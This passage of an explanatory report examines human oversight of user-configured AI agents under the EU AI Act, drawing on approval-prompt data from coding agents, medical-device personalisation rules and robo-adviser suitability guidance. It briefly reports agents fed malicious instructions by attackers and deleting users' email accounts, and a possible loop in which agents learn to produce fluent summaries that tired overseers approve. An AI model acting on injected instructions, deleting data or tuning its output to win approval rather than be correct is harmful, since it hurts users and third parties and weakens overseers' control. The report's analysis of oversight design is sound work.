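Now suppose Clara works for a chain of nurseries and uses the agent to hire carers. The chain is the deployer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a deployer takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how people use it, and employees who act within the deployer's procedures and under its control are not deployers themselves. The chain must therefore assign oversight to somebody, and Article 26 does not prevent it from choosing Clara.

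But the company does have to choose the user as the overseer. An approval prompt on her screen does not assign her that role, and her job title is weak evidence that the company did. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough. McClune observes that the overseer is usually an existing employee. This is legal, but that person still has to meet the Act's conditions.

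*Competence* would mean that Clara can judge what she is asked to approve. She can probably tell whether a rejection is fair to an applicant for a carer's job. But she may not know whether a command that changes access to a database is safe, in which case her approval provides little oversight. The chain could solve this by having Clara decide about applicants and the IT department decide about commands.

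Mitchell and colleagues suggest training overseers in which errors to expect, how to tell a fluent answer from a correct one, and how to notice when their attention is slipping. They also want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI. Clara would rank some applications by hand every month so she could still recognise a bad ranking.

*Authority* has to include the power to refuse an action or stop the agent without justifying the lost time. It should not automatically include the power to switch off the prompts. If a user can grant her agent unlimited standing permissions when she is busy, she can end the oversight her employer assigned to her. A company that relies on its users as overseers should therefore limit the permissions they can grant and make those permissions expire. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* similarly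 recommends that interventions in automated processes lapse after a set time or event, so that nobody can forget to switch back.

### What users do with approval prompts

Most of the evidence on approvals comes from programmers and from companies that sell coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined the company's own agent, Claude Code, whose default settings at the time required approval of each action. Among people who had signed up since September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

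The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a news site, was more sceptical, concluding from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

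Users' reasons for interrupting give the sceptical reading some support. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Someone who stops an agent because it is slow isn't overseeing it in the sense of Article 14. Anthropic adds that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks, which need more input. Still, a user who interrupts to correct a misunderstanding achieves something that no approval prompt would have.

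In August, Anthropic published further figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Of all users, 62% had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python".

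The gap between 3% and 39% is probably the most useful finding here. People do object when the question concerns their own aims and comes at a natural break in the work. Some of those rejections will reflect taste, though, and a plan is only a forecast of what the agent will do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers wrongly relied on the plan to predict the agent's later actions, and they recommend that the agent also present a completed batch of related actions for review. Clara would then see the shortlist, the rejected applications and the draft replies together before the agent sends anything.

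### What usage logs cannot show

A log records that a user clicked "approve", but not whether she should have. Suppose two users each receive 10,000 prompts, ten of them for dangerous actions, and each refuses 300, which gives both an approval rate of 97%. One refuses all ten dangerous actions and 290 harmless ones, while the other refuses 300 harmless actions and approves all ten dangerous ones.

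Researchers can measure whether approvals are correct only if they know the right answer in advance. Anthropic did this in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The command was refused by 143 testers (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

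Anthropic reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people blocked six that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Person refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If the agent had stopped whenever either the check or the person objected, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The person, who read the same prompts as the check, therefore added little protection, raising the detection rate by about half a percentage point. Of the 116 commands the check missed, people caught about 5%, less than half their usual rate.

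Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

Testers in the experiment had no real project to lose, which may have made them careless. The experiment measured only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the automated check would have blocked. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why the check was becoming the default. Such bias could explain part of the gap between 13.6% and 89%, but hardly all of it.

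Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

None of this measures how well people judge decisions about other people. An unfair shortlist doesn't fail a test the way faulty code can, and Anthropic acknowledges that supervision may develop differently where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it. The hiring experiments showed that people can follow biased advice without noticing. Clara might judge better than the testers because she cares about the outcome, or worse because she won't find out when she is wrong.

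### The case for leaving oversight to the user

A user knows things that a central reviewer would have to ask about. Gomes and McPeak observe that the same action can be harmless in one situation and unacceptable in another, depending on what the user asked for. If the agent is about to delete a folder called "applications_old", only Clara knows whether she still needs it. She also knows her settings, so nobody has to explain to her why the ranking favours people who live nearby.

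Review by users also grows with use, because each new agent comes with a user who oversees that one configuration. The employer doesn't need to group configurations or work out sample sizes.

But the time users spend answering prompts still costs money. If 1,000 employees each answer 40 prompts a day, at 15 seconds per prompt, on 220 days a year, they spend about 36,700 hours, the equivalent of nearly 23 full-time posts. At the €40 an hour used for the staffing agency, that costs almost €1.5 million, although no budget will list it as oversight. If automated review cut the prompts by the same proportion as in OpenAI's snapshot, from 720 to three, each employee would see about one every six working days. Even at two minutes per prompt, answering them would then take less than one full-time post across the whole company.

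Users would also be more likely to read prompts carefully if there were fewer of them. Anthropic argues that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and would benefit if regulators agreed, but its argument is supported by the experiment and by Baum and Laux's distinction between approving decisions and supervising a system.

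### Habit, self-interest and people outside the conversation

Mitchell and colleagues argue that tired users are only part of the problem. They draw on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able she is to take over when it fails. They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve any fluent summary, the agent learns to produce fluent summaries. The evidence for lasting harm to people's skills is still early, and much of it comes from other kinds of automation. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure it in a deployed agent.

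Critics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns results for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They propose breaks, rotation between tasks and planted errors. An employer can arrange all three, but Clara, at home, has no colleague to take over from her. For the employer, monitoring its overseers is also a form of workplace surveillance.

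Self-interest is harder to train away. Clara wants to fill the post by Monday, and approving the agent's list saves her an evening. Her manager may also judge her by how quickly she fills vacancies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an overseer should not benefit from approval of the output, and that employers remove targets that discourage scrutiny. Taken strictly, the first recommendation would prevent a user from being the only overseer of her own agent. That seems too strict for most office work, where a user checks a spreadsheet because she wants it to be correct.

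Clara's own interest stops being a safeguard when a mistake harms someone else. The applicant with two children didn't choose the rule that put her at the bottom of the list, and she will never see the approval prompt. Clara has no reason to reject the ranking, because it does what she asked. Technical failures can also harm outsiders. Fortune (2026) reports that some users of OpenClaw, an always-on personal agent, described data breaches after attackers had fed it malicious instructions, while others said it had deleted email accounts. A mailbox also contains messages from other people, who never agreed to the risk.

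The user can therefore be the main overseer of actions that mainly affect her. When an agent's work affects other people's rights, it needs a second reviewer who did not choose the settings, just as the recruiters' weights needed one. This is inferred from Article 14's aim of protecting fundamental rights, since the Act does not expressly require a second person here.

Mandatory approval remains useful for the small share of actions that can't be undone. In Anthropic's February sample of 998,481 individual actions by agents that customers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). If only such actions needed approval, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would ask its user about four of them. The figure is rough, because an AI model classified the actions without seeing the whole system, and half of the actions came from software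 development. For an agent that mainly answers email, the share of irreversible actions would be much higher.

### Common limits beneath personal values

Another way to protect outsiders is to let users choose their own values within limits they cannot change. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of this. Its "superego" is a separate AI component that checks an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out.

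The user picks one or more "constitutions", which are ready-made sets of rules, such as those of a vegan diet, a religious tradition or a company's code of ethics. She sets each to a level from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). No user can switch off the "universal ethical floor", a set of basic rules beneath all the constitutions. The superego compares each planned action with the floor and the chosen constitutions. It can allow the action, block it, change it or ask the user.

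Watson and colleagues report that the superego reduced harm scores by up to 98.3% in standard tests with harmful requests. This is good evidence that such a check can stop openly harmful tasks, but weaker evidence for Clara's case, because a preference for applicants without children may look like an ordinary personal choice. The result would depend on whether the floor contains a specific rule about such preferences.

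The choice of what goes into the floor is therefore critical. A constitution can be unfair, and setting it to level 5 would make the agent apply its unfair rules more strictly. When rules conflict or a case is unclear, the superego may ask the user. This makes sense for a dinner menu, but in a conflict between the user and a job applicant, the user has a stake in the answer. Rules that protect other people have to be in the floor, where the user cannot weaken them, or in a middle layer that the employer controls. The nursery chain could use such a layer to prohibit the use of family circumstances in any ranking and require a second person to read every rejection.

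Shared rule sets could also make oversight cheaper. Watson and colleagues have built a prototype marketplace where people can publish constitutions and adapt other people's. If 600 of 1,000 employees used the same constitution at the same level, a reviewer could examine it once and then concentrate on the adapted versions. Constitutions can still interact in unexpected ways when combined, so she would also need to test the common combinations.

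### Whether an automated check is human oversight

Articles 14 and 26 require oversight by natural persons, so automated checks such as the superego and the coding agents' reviewers cannot be the overseer, even though they do much of what people expect from one. They examine every action submitted to them, and in Anthropic's experiment the check performed as well late in a session as at the start.

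The check can be one of the measures a provider builds into a system so that people can oversee it. A person would then set or approve the limits, see what the check has blocked and allowed, correct its mistakes and stop the agent. This resembles the anticipatory oversight Baum and Laux describe. Choosing a constitution from a menu and never looking at the results would not be enough.

At the nursery chain, the person reviewing the check should read all its refusals and a random sample of what it let through. She should also read some rankings that never reached the check because the agent needed no extra permission to produce them. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when the work involves high-stakes changes to live systems, and a decision about who gets a job deserves at least as much care.

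## Medical software that adapts to a patient within approved limits

Clara's employer could let her choose her agent's values within limits she cannot change. Makers of medical devices have dealt with a similar problem for much longer, because a device often has to fit one patient but a full assessment for every patient would be impractical. The maker therefore has a range of versions assessed at once, and doctors may use any version within it. Standardised configurations apply this idea to software by letting users choose only from options or ranges that somebody has assessed in advance.

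### Three ways to fit a device to a patient

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Definitions for Personalized Medical Devices* (2018) distinguishes three kinds of device:

| Kind | How the device comes to fit | Who is responsible for the design | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom-made | A health professional specifies it in writing for one person, because nothing on the market is adequate | The professional, for the features specified | An artificial neck disc for a man 7 feet 2 inches tall |
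| Patient-matched | The maker scales or shapes it within a validated range | The maker | A jaw implant that a trained surgeon tailors with the maker's software |
| Adaptable | Somebody adjusts a mass-produced device, following validated instructions | The maker | A mouthpiece for sleep apnoea that the patient adjusts |

Many countries exempt custom-made devices from some of the usual requirements. Regulators had expected such devices to be rare or low-risk, but 3D printing from patient scans made individual implants possible on a commercial scale, and some regulators noticed questionable uses of the exemption. IMDRF's *Personalized Medical Devices* (2023) treats patient-matched devices as mass-produced devices that vary within a specified range, so the ordinary rules apply to them. Citeline's *Regulating Custom-Made Devices Under EU MDR* reports that the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group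 has endorsed a document clarifying the same three categories IMDRF uses, which are custom-made, patient-matched and adaptable devices.

These categories concern anatomy and physiology, so they apply to a hiring tool only by analogy. But given the history of the exemption, a software vendor shouldn't be able to treat a thousand versions of the same design as a thousand one-off products. A hiring tool with a slider resembles an adaptable device, since the vendor supplies the same tool to everyone and each recruiter adjusts it. An agent built from free-text instructions is closer to a custom-made device, except that no authorised professional takes responsibility for its design.

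The manufacturer of an adaptable device must show that the permitted adjustments do not make it less safe or effective, including when it is used with other components, if any. It must also consider whether the people adjusting the device can do so properly, and may require them to have training, test the adjusted device and keep records. A person who adapts a device for a patient according to the instructions does not become its manufacturer unless the adaptation changes the intended use. The AI Act treats a deployer that stays within the intended purpose in a similar way.

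IMDRF recommends that makers of patient-matched devices keep the matching information for at least five years, or fifteen for implants, and longer if the device lasts longer. If an employer kept its recruiters' settings only for the six months the AI Act requires for logs, it might be unable to explain a ranking when an applicant complained a year later.

### Limits for a ventilator program

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a hypothetical AI program that recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider can then program into the machine. The FDA gives no figures, so the limits below are invented to show the method and are not medical advice.

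Suppose the program recommends the volume of each breath and the number of breaths per minute. A single range of volumes for all adults would be unsafe, because 600 ml is 8 ml per kilogram for a patient of 75 kg but 12 ml per kilogram for one of 50 kg. The maker therefore sets limits relative to body weight, as predicted from height and sex. It allows 6 to 8 ml per kilogram for each breath, and 12 to 24 breaths a minute. Multiplying the two settings gives the air per minute:

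air per minute = volume per breath × breaths per minute

Suppose also that the maker's tests show 90 to 160 ml per kilogram per minute to be acceptable. The extreme combinations are:

| Volume per breath (ml/kg) | Breaths per minute | Air per minute (ml/kg) | For a 50 kg patient | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 72 | 3.6 litres | No, too little |
| 6 | 24 | 144 | 7.2 litres | Yes |
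| 8 | 12 | 96 | 4.8 litres | Yes |
| 8 | 24 | 192 | 9.6 litres | No, too much |

Two of the four combinations are unacceptable even though each setting is within its own range. The maker needs a third limit, on the two settings multiplied together.

IMDRF asks makers of patient-matched devices to look for such "limiting configurations" and suggests testing the worst cases through simulation or on physical samples. This saves a lot of work when the worst case lies at the edge of the range. Air per minute rises whenever either setting rises, so no combination in the middle can be more extreme than the four in the table. With a hiring tool, the worst case can lie in the middle. In the earlier example with two groups of applicants, half of one group passed at each end of the slider, but nobody in that group passed in the middle.

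The number of extreme combinations also doubles with every added setting. Two settings have four, ten have 1,024 and twenty have more than a million. A maker that wants to rely on this kind of test should therefore offer few settings, or show that some of them don't affect each other.

Limits restrict how wrong a recommendation can be, but a recommendation within them can still be wrong for a particular patient. A breath volume of 8 ml per kilogram, for example, may be within the range and still be too much for a patient with damaged lungs. The maker must therefore also test how the program chooses values within the limits, and the clinician must judge whether those values suit her patient. She doesn't have to repeat the maker's safety tests for each patient, but she needs to see the recommended values, the limits and how close the values are to them.

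The maker must also decide in advance what the program does when something goes wrong. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that an overseer can halt a high-risk system in a safe state. Switching off a ventilator is not safe, so if the program receives implausible data or calculates a value outside its limits, it should stop making recommendations, leave the clinician's last settings in place and raise an alarm. For a different device, the safe state might be a default setting or a complete stop.

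### What Article 43(4) allows

The ventilator program could also continue to learn after a hospital starts using it. Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, as Schnurr explains it, changes to a learning system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in the initial conformity assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment, because changes beyond those limits could create new risks.

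Judging by the purpose of the rule, "determined in advance" in Article 43(4) probably means that the provider must define what may change, how far it may change and how to test the result. A provider cannot predict everything a model will learn, so if the phrase required predicting every change, the article would exempt almost nothing.

Article 43(4) covers systems that keep learning, so it does not literally apply when a doctor moves an alarm threshold. It probably doesn't need to, because a setting that the maker offered, limited and tested is a planned change, like a recruiter changing a weight within an assessed range. Article 43(4) is still a good guide to the evidence a maker should have. If a maker must document the limits of what a model may learn, it would be wise to document the limits of what a user may set in the same way.

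Some personalised systems adapt to a doctor by learning from her corrections, even if she has never opened a settings menu. According to Schnurr, performance changes that result from user interactions may be exempt if the provider anticipated and assessed them.

The Act does not list permitted changes. Schnurr suggests drawing on the Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance on software changes (MDCG 2020-3), which gives examples of significant and non-significant changes and a flowchart for telling them apart. MDCG 2020-3 is more useful as a model for presenting such guidance than as a source of thresholds, because it concerns transitional rules for devices certified under older EU directives. Under the AI Act, whether a change is a substantial modification can also depend on human oversight.

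Schnurr also points to draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The guidance's test for a software update is whether it introduces new or greater risks that the original assessment did not anticipate. A maker could apply the same test to each setting it plans to offer.

### Change plans in the United States

The FDA has a more detailed procedure for changes planned in advance. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan together with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises both, the maker can later carry out the planned changes without a new application. The plan has three parts:

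- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the maker expects afterwards.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and install the update. It includes the criteria that each change must meet.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

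These details come from the December 2024 text. The FDA issued a new edition in August 2025, which still recommends the same three parts.

The guidance expressly covers changes that differ between hospitals or individual patients. The maker has to state whether a change will be the same on all devices, which local conditions justify a difference, and how often it expects to update the software. The FDA suggests clear limits on how far the software can change automatically. The instructions and other labelling should describe the current version, including site-specific changes, so a doctor who works at two hospitals can find out that their ventilator programs differ.

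In the FDA's example, the maker plans to retrain the ventilator program for patients with a particular condition, for whom it previously had too little data. It tests the new version against patient outcomes and adverse events, as the protocol requires, and installs it only at the relevant sites. The maker doesn't need to submit a new application for this. But it does need to submit one if it has to establish the correct answers by a different method from the one in the protocol, even though it had planned the retraining.

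If a version fails its tests and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record this and not install the version. The FDA is less definite about changes that cause problems after installation, and mentions returning to a previous version only in a list of questions for the maker to consider.

An improvement can also fall outside a plan. In another example, the maker of a patient monitor retrains it to detect instability better and finds that it can now predict instability before it begins. The plan did not mention prediction, so the maker needs a new application before it can offer that feature. The same applies if a maker gives patients a skin-lesion program designed for healthcare providers, because untrained users bring new risks. Similarly, for configurable AI in general, a range of settings that is safe for a trained clinician may not be safe for everyone.

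Change control plans are only partly comparable to user settings, because they cover changes by the maker that would otherwise require a new application. A doctor who picks a value within the authorised range is using the device as approved, so she needs no such plan. The guidance shows that a regulator can accept versions that differ by site or patient, but it offers little support for versions that users invent themselves. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. *PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that a senior FDA official likewise advised makers to be specific and to include only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

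Local versions also require local evidence, which may be scarce. Suppose a small hospital has forty patients with the condition and the retrained program makes no serious error with any of them. With 95% confidence, this rules out only error rates above about 7%. For a version adapted to a single patient, the maker will have even less evidence before the patient starts using it. The maker therefore has to validate the process that produces individual versions, by applying it to many patients and checking the results. IMDRF's definition of patient-matched devices likewise refers to a production process that a maker can validate and reproduce.

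### Medical devices after the 2026 amendments

The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that medical devices, unlike machinery, stayed directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules after the July 2026 amendments. A device is high-risk under this route only if EU product law requires an outside body to assess it.

Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess medical devices, says makers will go through a single assessment procedure covering both the AI Act and device law. But it warns that these bodies may need a new designation under the AI Act before they can do the work.

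The industry association MedTech Europe was disappointed, because it had wanted the AI requirements to apply through device law alone (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). Team-NB considers the difference small for developers, because lawmakers would otherwise have transferred the same requirements into device law. The arrangement may change again. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the primary framework.

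A major advantage of the medical model is that the maker of a high-risk device must convince an outside body that its range of settings is safe. The vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own range of settings, so an employer that wants to rely on that assessment should ask to see which settings the vendor tested and what it found.

### When an approved update disturbs other systems

An assessed range can be sound for one device but still cause problems when other systems use that device's output. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days. System B suggests doses of anaesthetic, with more cautious doses for patients A rates as high-risk. System C monitors patients on the ward and uses tighter alarm thresholds for the same group. System D uses C's results to help allocate beds and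 plan discharges.

A's vendor then retrains its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared the update in a change control plan, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the vendors of B and C had validated their systems with A's old scores. C may now perform worse, even though C itself has not changed.

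As an invented example, suppose A used to overestimate the risk for elderly patients, and the update moves 1,000 of them from the high-risk to the low-risk group. Their health has not changed, but C now applies looser thresholds to them. If 50 of them deteriorate, and C misses 2% of such cases with tight thresholds and 10% with loose ones, the expected number of missed cases rises from one to five. C also raises fewer false alarms, so the staff may think it has improved.

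Checking whether each of A's scores is within C's permitted range would not reveal the problem, because C has always accepted low scores. The number of elderly patients who receive a low score has changed, so the hospital would have to monitor the distribution of scores as well as the individual values.

Schnurr uses the example to ask who should be responsible when the combined risk has changed but no single system has undergone a substantial modification. The Act's definition gives no clear answer. The FDA asks makers to consider whether their software's output affects other devices. That would help here, but A's vendor can test only the connections it knows about, and the hospital is in the best position to know them all.

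The hospital should keep a list of which systems use which outputs, and its contracts should require vendors to announce updates. Before installing a new version of system A, it could run past patients' records through the old and new versions and pass both sets of scores to systems B, C and D. If C misses more cases with the new scores, the hospital can postpone the update until C's vendor has adjusted the thresholds. The AI Act does not prescribe this test, but the test would help the hospital meet its duty to monitor how its systems operate.

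Personal settings multiply such connections. A recruiter who sets a cut-off of 75 bases it on the scores she knows. If the vendor updates the scoring model and typical scores rise by five points, her cut-off becomes less strict even though she has not changed it. If forty recruiters have each set a cut-off, one update changes how strict all forty are. An assessed range for the cut-off is therefore valid only for the model version the vendor tested it with.

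### Free text and open-ended tools

Numerical settings are easier to test than written instructions because results at some values are evidence about the values between them. If a ventilator program works well at 6, 7 and 8 ml per kilogram, there is some reason to expect that it will also work at 7.5. Written instructions can differ by three letters and have opposite effects, as with "Prefer applicants with research experience" and "Prefer applicants without research experience."

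There are also far too many possible sentences to test. Just 1,000 common words can form 10^60 different sequences of twenty words. Most would be nonsense, but nobody could list the meaningful ones. Tools add further possibilities. An agent with ten tools can use them in 100,000 different five-step sequences, before counting what it writes or requests at each step.

A maker that told the FDA "users may enter any instruction" would not be describing a specific change that it could validate. For the same reason, a provider under the AI Act could hardly claim to have assessed everything users might write. Testing a sample of typical and deliberately difficult instructions would provide useful evidence, but it would not establish a limit as a maximum volume does.

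A provider can still standardise parts of such a system. It could replace the text box with a menu of tested criteria, let users fill in only certain fields and restrict the agent to a few tools. The university's group leader could then choose "publications in relevant journals" from a list and give it up to 20% of the weight, but she could not write her own rule. Some users would lose the flexibility they bought the system for.

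Another option is to let users write any instructions but limit what the system can do. For example, a ventilator program could accept free text but be able to recommend only values within the tested range. This works less well in recruitment, where each rejection is a permitted action but the harm may lie in who is rejected overall.

Validation is easier in medicine than in hiring, even when the settings are numerical. A clinician can often measure within minutes whether a patient is getting enough oxygen, but an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. A hiring vendor can test whether a setting treats groups differently, but showing that the setting selects the right people is harder.

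A provider could handle unusual needs by borrowing from the rules on custom-made devices. IMDRF expects a written request from a professional who takes responsibility for the special features, and the maker must document any safety or performance requirement that the device does not fully meet and justify the shortfall. A group leader who needs a criterion that isn't on the menu could likewise request it in writing, and a qualified reviewer could test that version before she uses it. This would cost far more per version than testing a range, so it is practical only if most users are content with the menu.

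## Automated investment advice that differs for every client

A client of an automated investment adviser, or robo-adviser, answers questions online, and the software then recommends a portfolio or manages one for her. Two clients may get quite different results, possibly without an employee reviewing either. EU financial law has long allowed this. Like the maker of an adaptable medical device, the firm prepares a limited range of versions in advance, but its own software chooses the version for each client.

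The main EU law on investment services is the directive MiFID II, which has applied since January 2018. A firm that gives investment advice or manages a portfolio must make sure that its advice or investment decisions suit the individual client. It has to find out what the client knows about investing, what she is investing for, how much risk she is willing to take and how much she could afford to lose. The last two can differ a lot. For example, a pensioner with few savings may be willing to take risks but unable to afford a loss.

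The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, explains the suitability duty in its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023). The firm remains responsible for suitability, so it may not ask clients to confirm that a product suits them, and a disclaimer does not reduce its duty. The guidelines cover services in which clients never deal with an employee. They do not require a person to check each recommendation, and most of the human work is on the algorithm instead.

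### What a firm must do about its algorithm

Under the guidelines, a firm that uses automated tools to assess suitability should at least:

- document the algorithm's purpose, scope and design, including its decision rules where relevant;
- write a test strategy and keep the test cases and results;
- control and record every change, and prevent unauthorised access;
- update the algorithm when markets or laws change in a way that affects it;
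- have procedures to detect errors and deal with them, for example by suspending advice that is likely to be unsuitable;
- assign enough people and technology to monitor the algorithm through timely review of the advice it gives;
- have somebody inside the firm sign off on all these steps.

This comes close to what Article 14 of the AI Act requires, with suspension in place of the stop button. ESMA also expects the staff who define the tool to understand the reasoning and risks behind it and to be able to review its advice. The guidelines don't specify how much advice staff should review, so a firm could sample advice from each client profile, much as the staffing agency sampled groups of configurations.

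The firm must also keep records of why it gave a piece of advice, including how it interpreted the client's answers and any later change to her profile. The Dutch financial supervisor AFM says in its *Guidance on the duty of care in (semi)automated portfolio management* (2018) that firms should use algorithms only if they can supervise them effectively.

### From answers to a portfolio

In this invented example, a firm offers three portfolios. The cautious one holds 20% shares, the balanced one 50% and the growth one 80%, with the rest in safe bonds. The software uses each client's answers to score her willingness to take risk, her ability to bear losses and the time until she needs the money, each from 0 to 10. (The firm checks her knowledge separately.) The software recommends the cautious portfolio if the average score is below 4, the growth portfolio if it is 7 or more, and the balanced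 portfolio otherwise.

| Client | Willingness | Ability | Time | Average | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Cautious |
| Farid | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 | Balanced |
| Greta | 8 | 9 | 10 | 9 | Growth |
| Hugo | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | Balanced |
| Ines | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Balanced |

Hugo earns well and likes risk, but he needs his €60,000 next spring to buy a flat. He has the same average as Farid, so he gets the same portfolio. If shares fall by 40% and bonds keep their value, he will be €12,000 short. The software had a record of when he needed the money, but his income and liking for risk offset it in the average.

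The firm could use the lowest score instead. Hugo would then get the cautious portfolio and lose €4,800 in the same crash. That is a smaller loss, but the portfolio is still wrong for him because he should be in a savings account, which the firm doesn't offer. The AFM recommends "exit questions" to keep out people whom a service does not suit, and asking Hugo when he needed the money would have screened him out at the start.

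If a firm individually assesses people who invest together, such as couples, and their profiles differ significantly, ESMA says the firm should go by the least experienced, the financially weakest or the most cautious person, or decline to advise them. ESMA considers averaging their knowledge unlikely to comply. Averaging one person's scores is legally different, but it can also hide a decisive fact.

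Ines has ordinary scores, but she owns €100,000 of shares in the carmaker she works for, and the questionnaire had no question about them. Once she puts €50,000 into the balanced portfolio, shares make up €125,000 of her €150,000, or 83%. Even if she put all the new money into bonds, shares would still make up two thirds. To get down to half, she would also have to sell €25,000 of the carmaker's shares, and none of the three portfolios comes with that advice. ESMA says firms should encourage clients to disclose investments they hold elsewhere, depending on the scope of the advice.

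An overseer could find Hugo's problem before he signed up. Three scores from 0 to 10 allow only 1,331 combinations, so the firm can run all of them through the rule. If a time score of 2 or less means the client needs the money within three years, 363 combinations describe such a client, and in 166 of them the averaging rule puts at least half of the money into shares. One test of the rule exposes a fault that someone reviewing individual recommendations might not notice for months. The test would never reveal Ines's problem, though, because it can only combine the answers the firm asks for.

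### Groups, contradictions and second thoughts

ESMA accepts model portfolios for clients with the same profile, although it says that tools which classify clients broadly are not fit for purpose. These positions are compatible because firms can do some of the work centrally. A committee may compare the costs of similar products for everyone in a profile, or weigh the costs and benefits of replacing one investment with another. The firm must still ensure that the products suit each client, and it needs controls to identify clients whose circumstances require closer review. If the firm has agreed an individual strategy with a client, ESMA considers it more appropriate to analyse a switch between investments for that client alone.

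One way to find the clients who need that closer look is to check for contradictory answers. ESMA's examples are a client with little experience and an aggressive attitude to risk, and a cautious client with ambitious goals. The software can ask the client to reconsider, or it can pass the case to an employee. A firm must also explain exactly how far people are involved in its service, and whether and how clients can contact a person. When it designs an online questionnaire, it should consider whether clients can get human help with the answers.

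Reviewing only the clients the software flags can save a lot of work. Suppose the firm has 50,000 clients and an employee needs 20 minutes for each case. Checking everyone once would take about 16,700 hours, or more than ten full-time posts. If the software flags 2% of clients, checking them would take 333 hours, about a fifth of one post. The saving depends on the software flagging the right clients. A check for conflicting answers would catch Hugo, but not Ines.

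Clients can also change their answers until they get the product they want, sometimes because a salesperson encouraged them to. ESMA suggests checking for profiles that change very often or just before a recommended investment. In a joint review of firms across Europe, ESMA (2021) found that some firms keep using the old profile during a cooling-off period, limit the number of changes or require a central team to approve them. Several national supervisors reported that firms' safeguards were missing or too weak.

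### What supervisors have found

In the joint review in 2020, 26 national authorities examined 206 firms, about half of them banks. The authorities could use ESMA's *MiFID II supervisory briefing on suitability* (2019), which contains sample questions for testing whether firms achieve the aims of the rules. Most of the firms used algorithms, which generally weighted and scored clients' information.

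ESMA found that firms complied adequately with the older parts of the duty, such as understanding clients and products. But some firms relied too much on clients' own opinion of their knowledge, and a minority asked how much risk clients wanted without finding out how much they could afford to lose. A few authorities also reported inadequate checks for inconsistent answers. In some firms, compliance staff were involved in every step, including controls on the algorithm, while in others they only checked occasionally afterwards.

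The explanations to clients were worse. A large majority of the suitability reports were automatic, standard text that did not mention the client's own information. Farid and Hugo would have received the same letter, so a reviewer who read only the letters could not have told the two clients apart. RegAlert's *Outcomes of the Suitability Test Investigation in Wealth Management and Investment Advice* (2022) reports that an AFM investigation of 13 firms and banks in 2020 and 2021 also found generic statements, along with inconsistent risk assessments in model portfolios.

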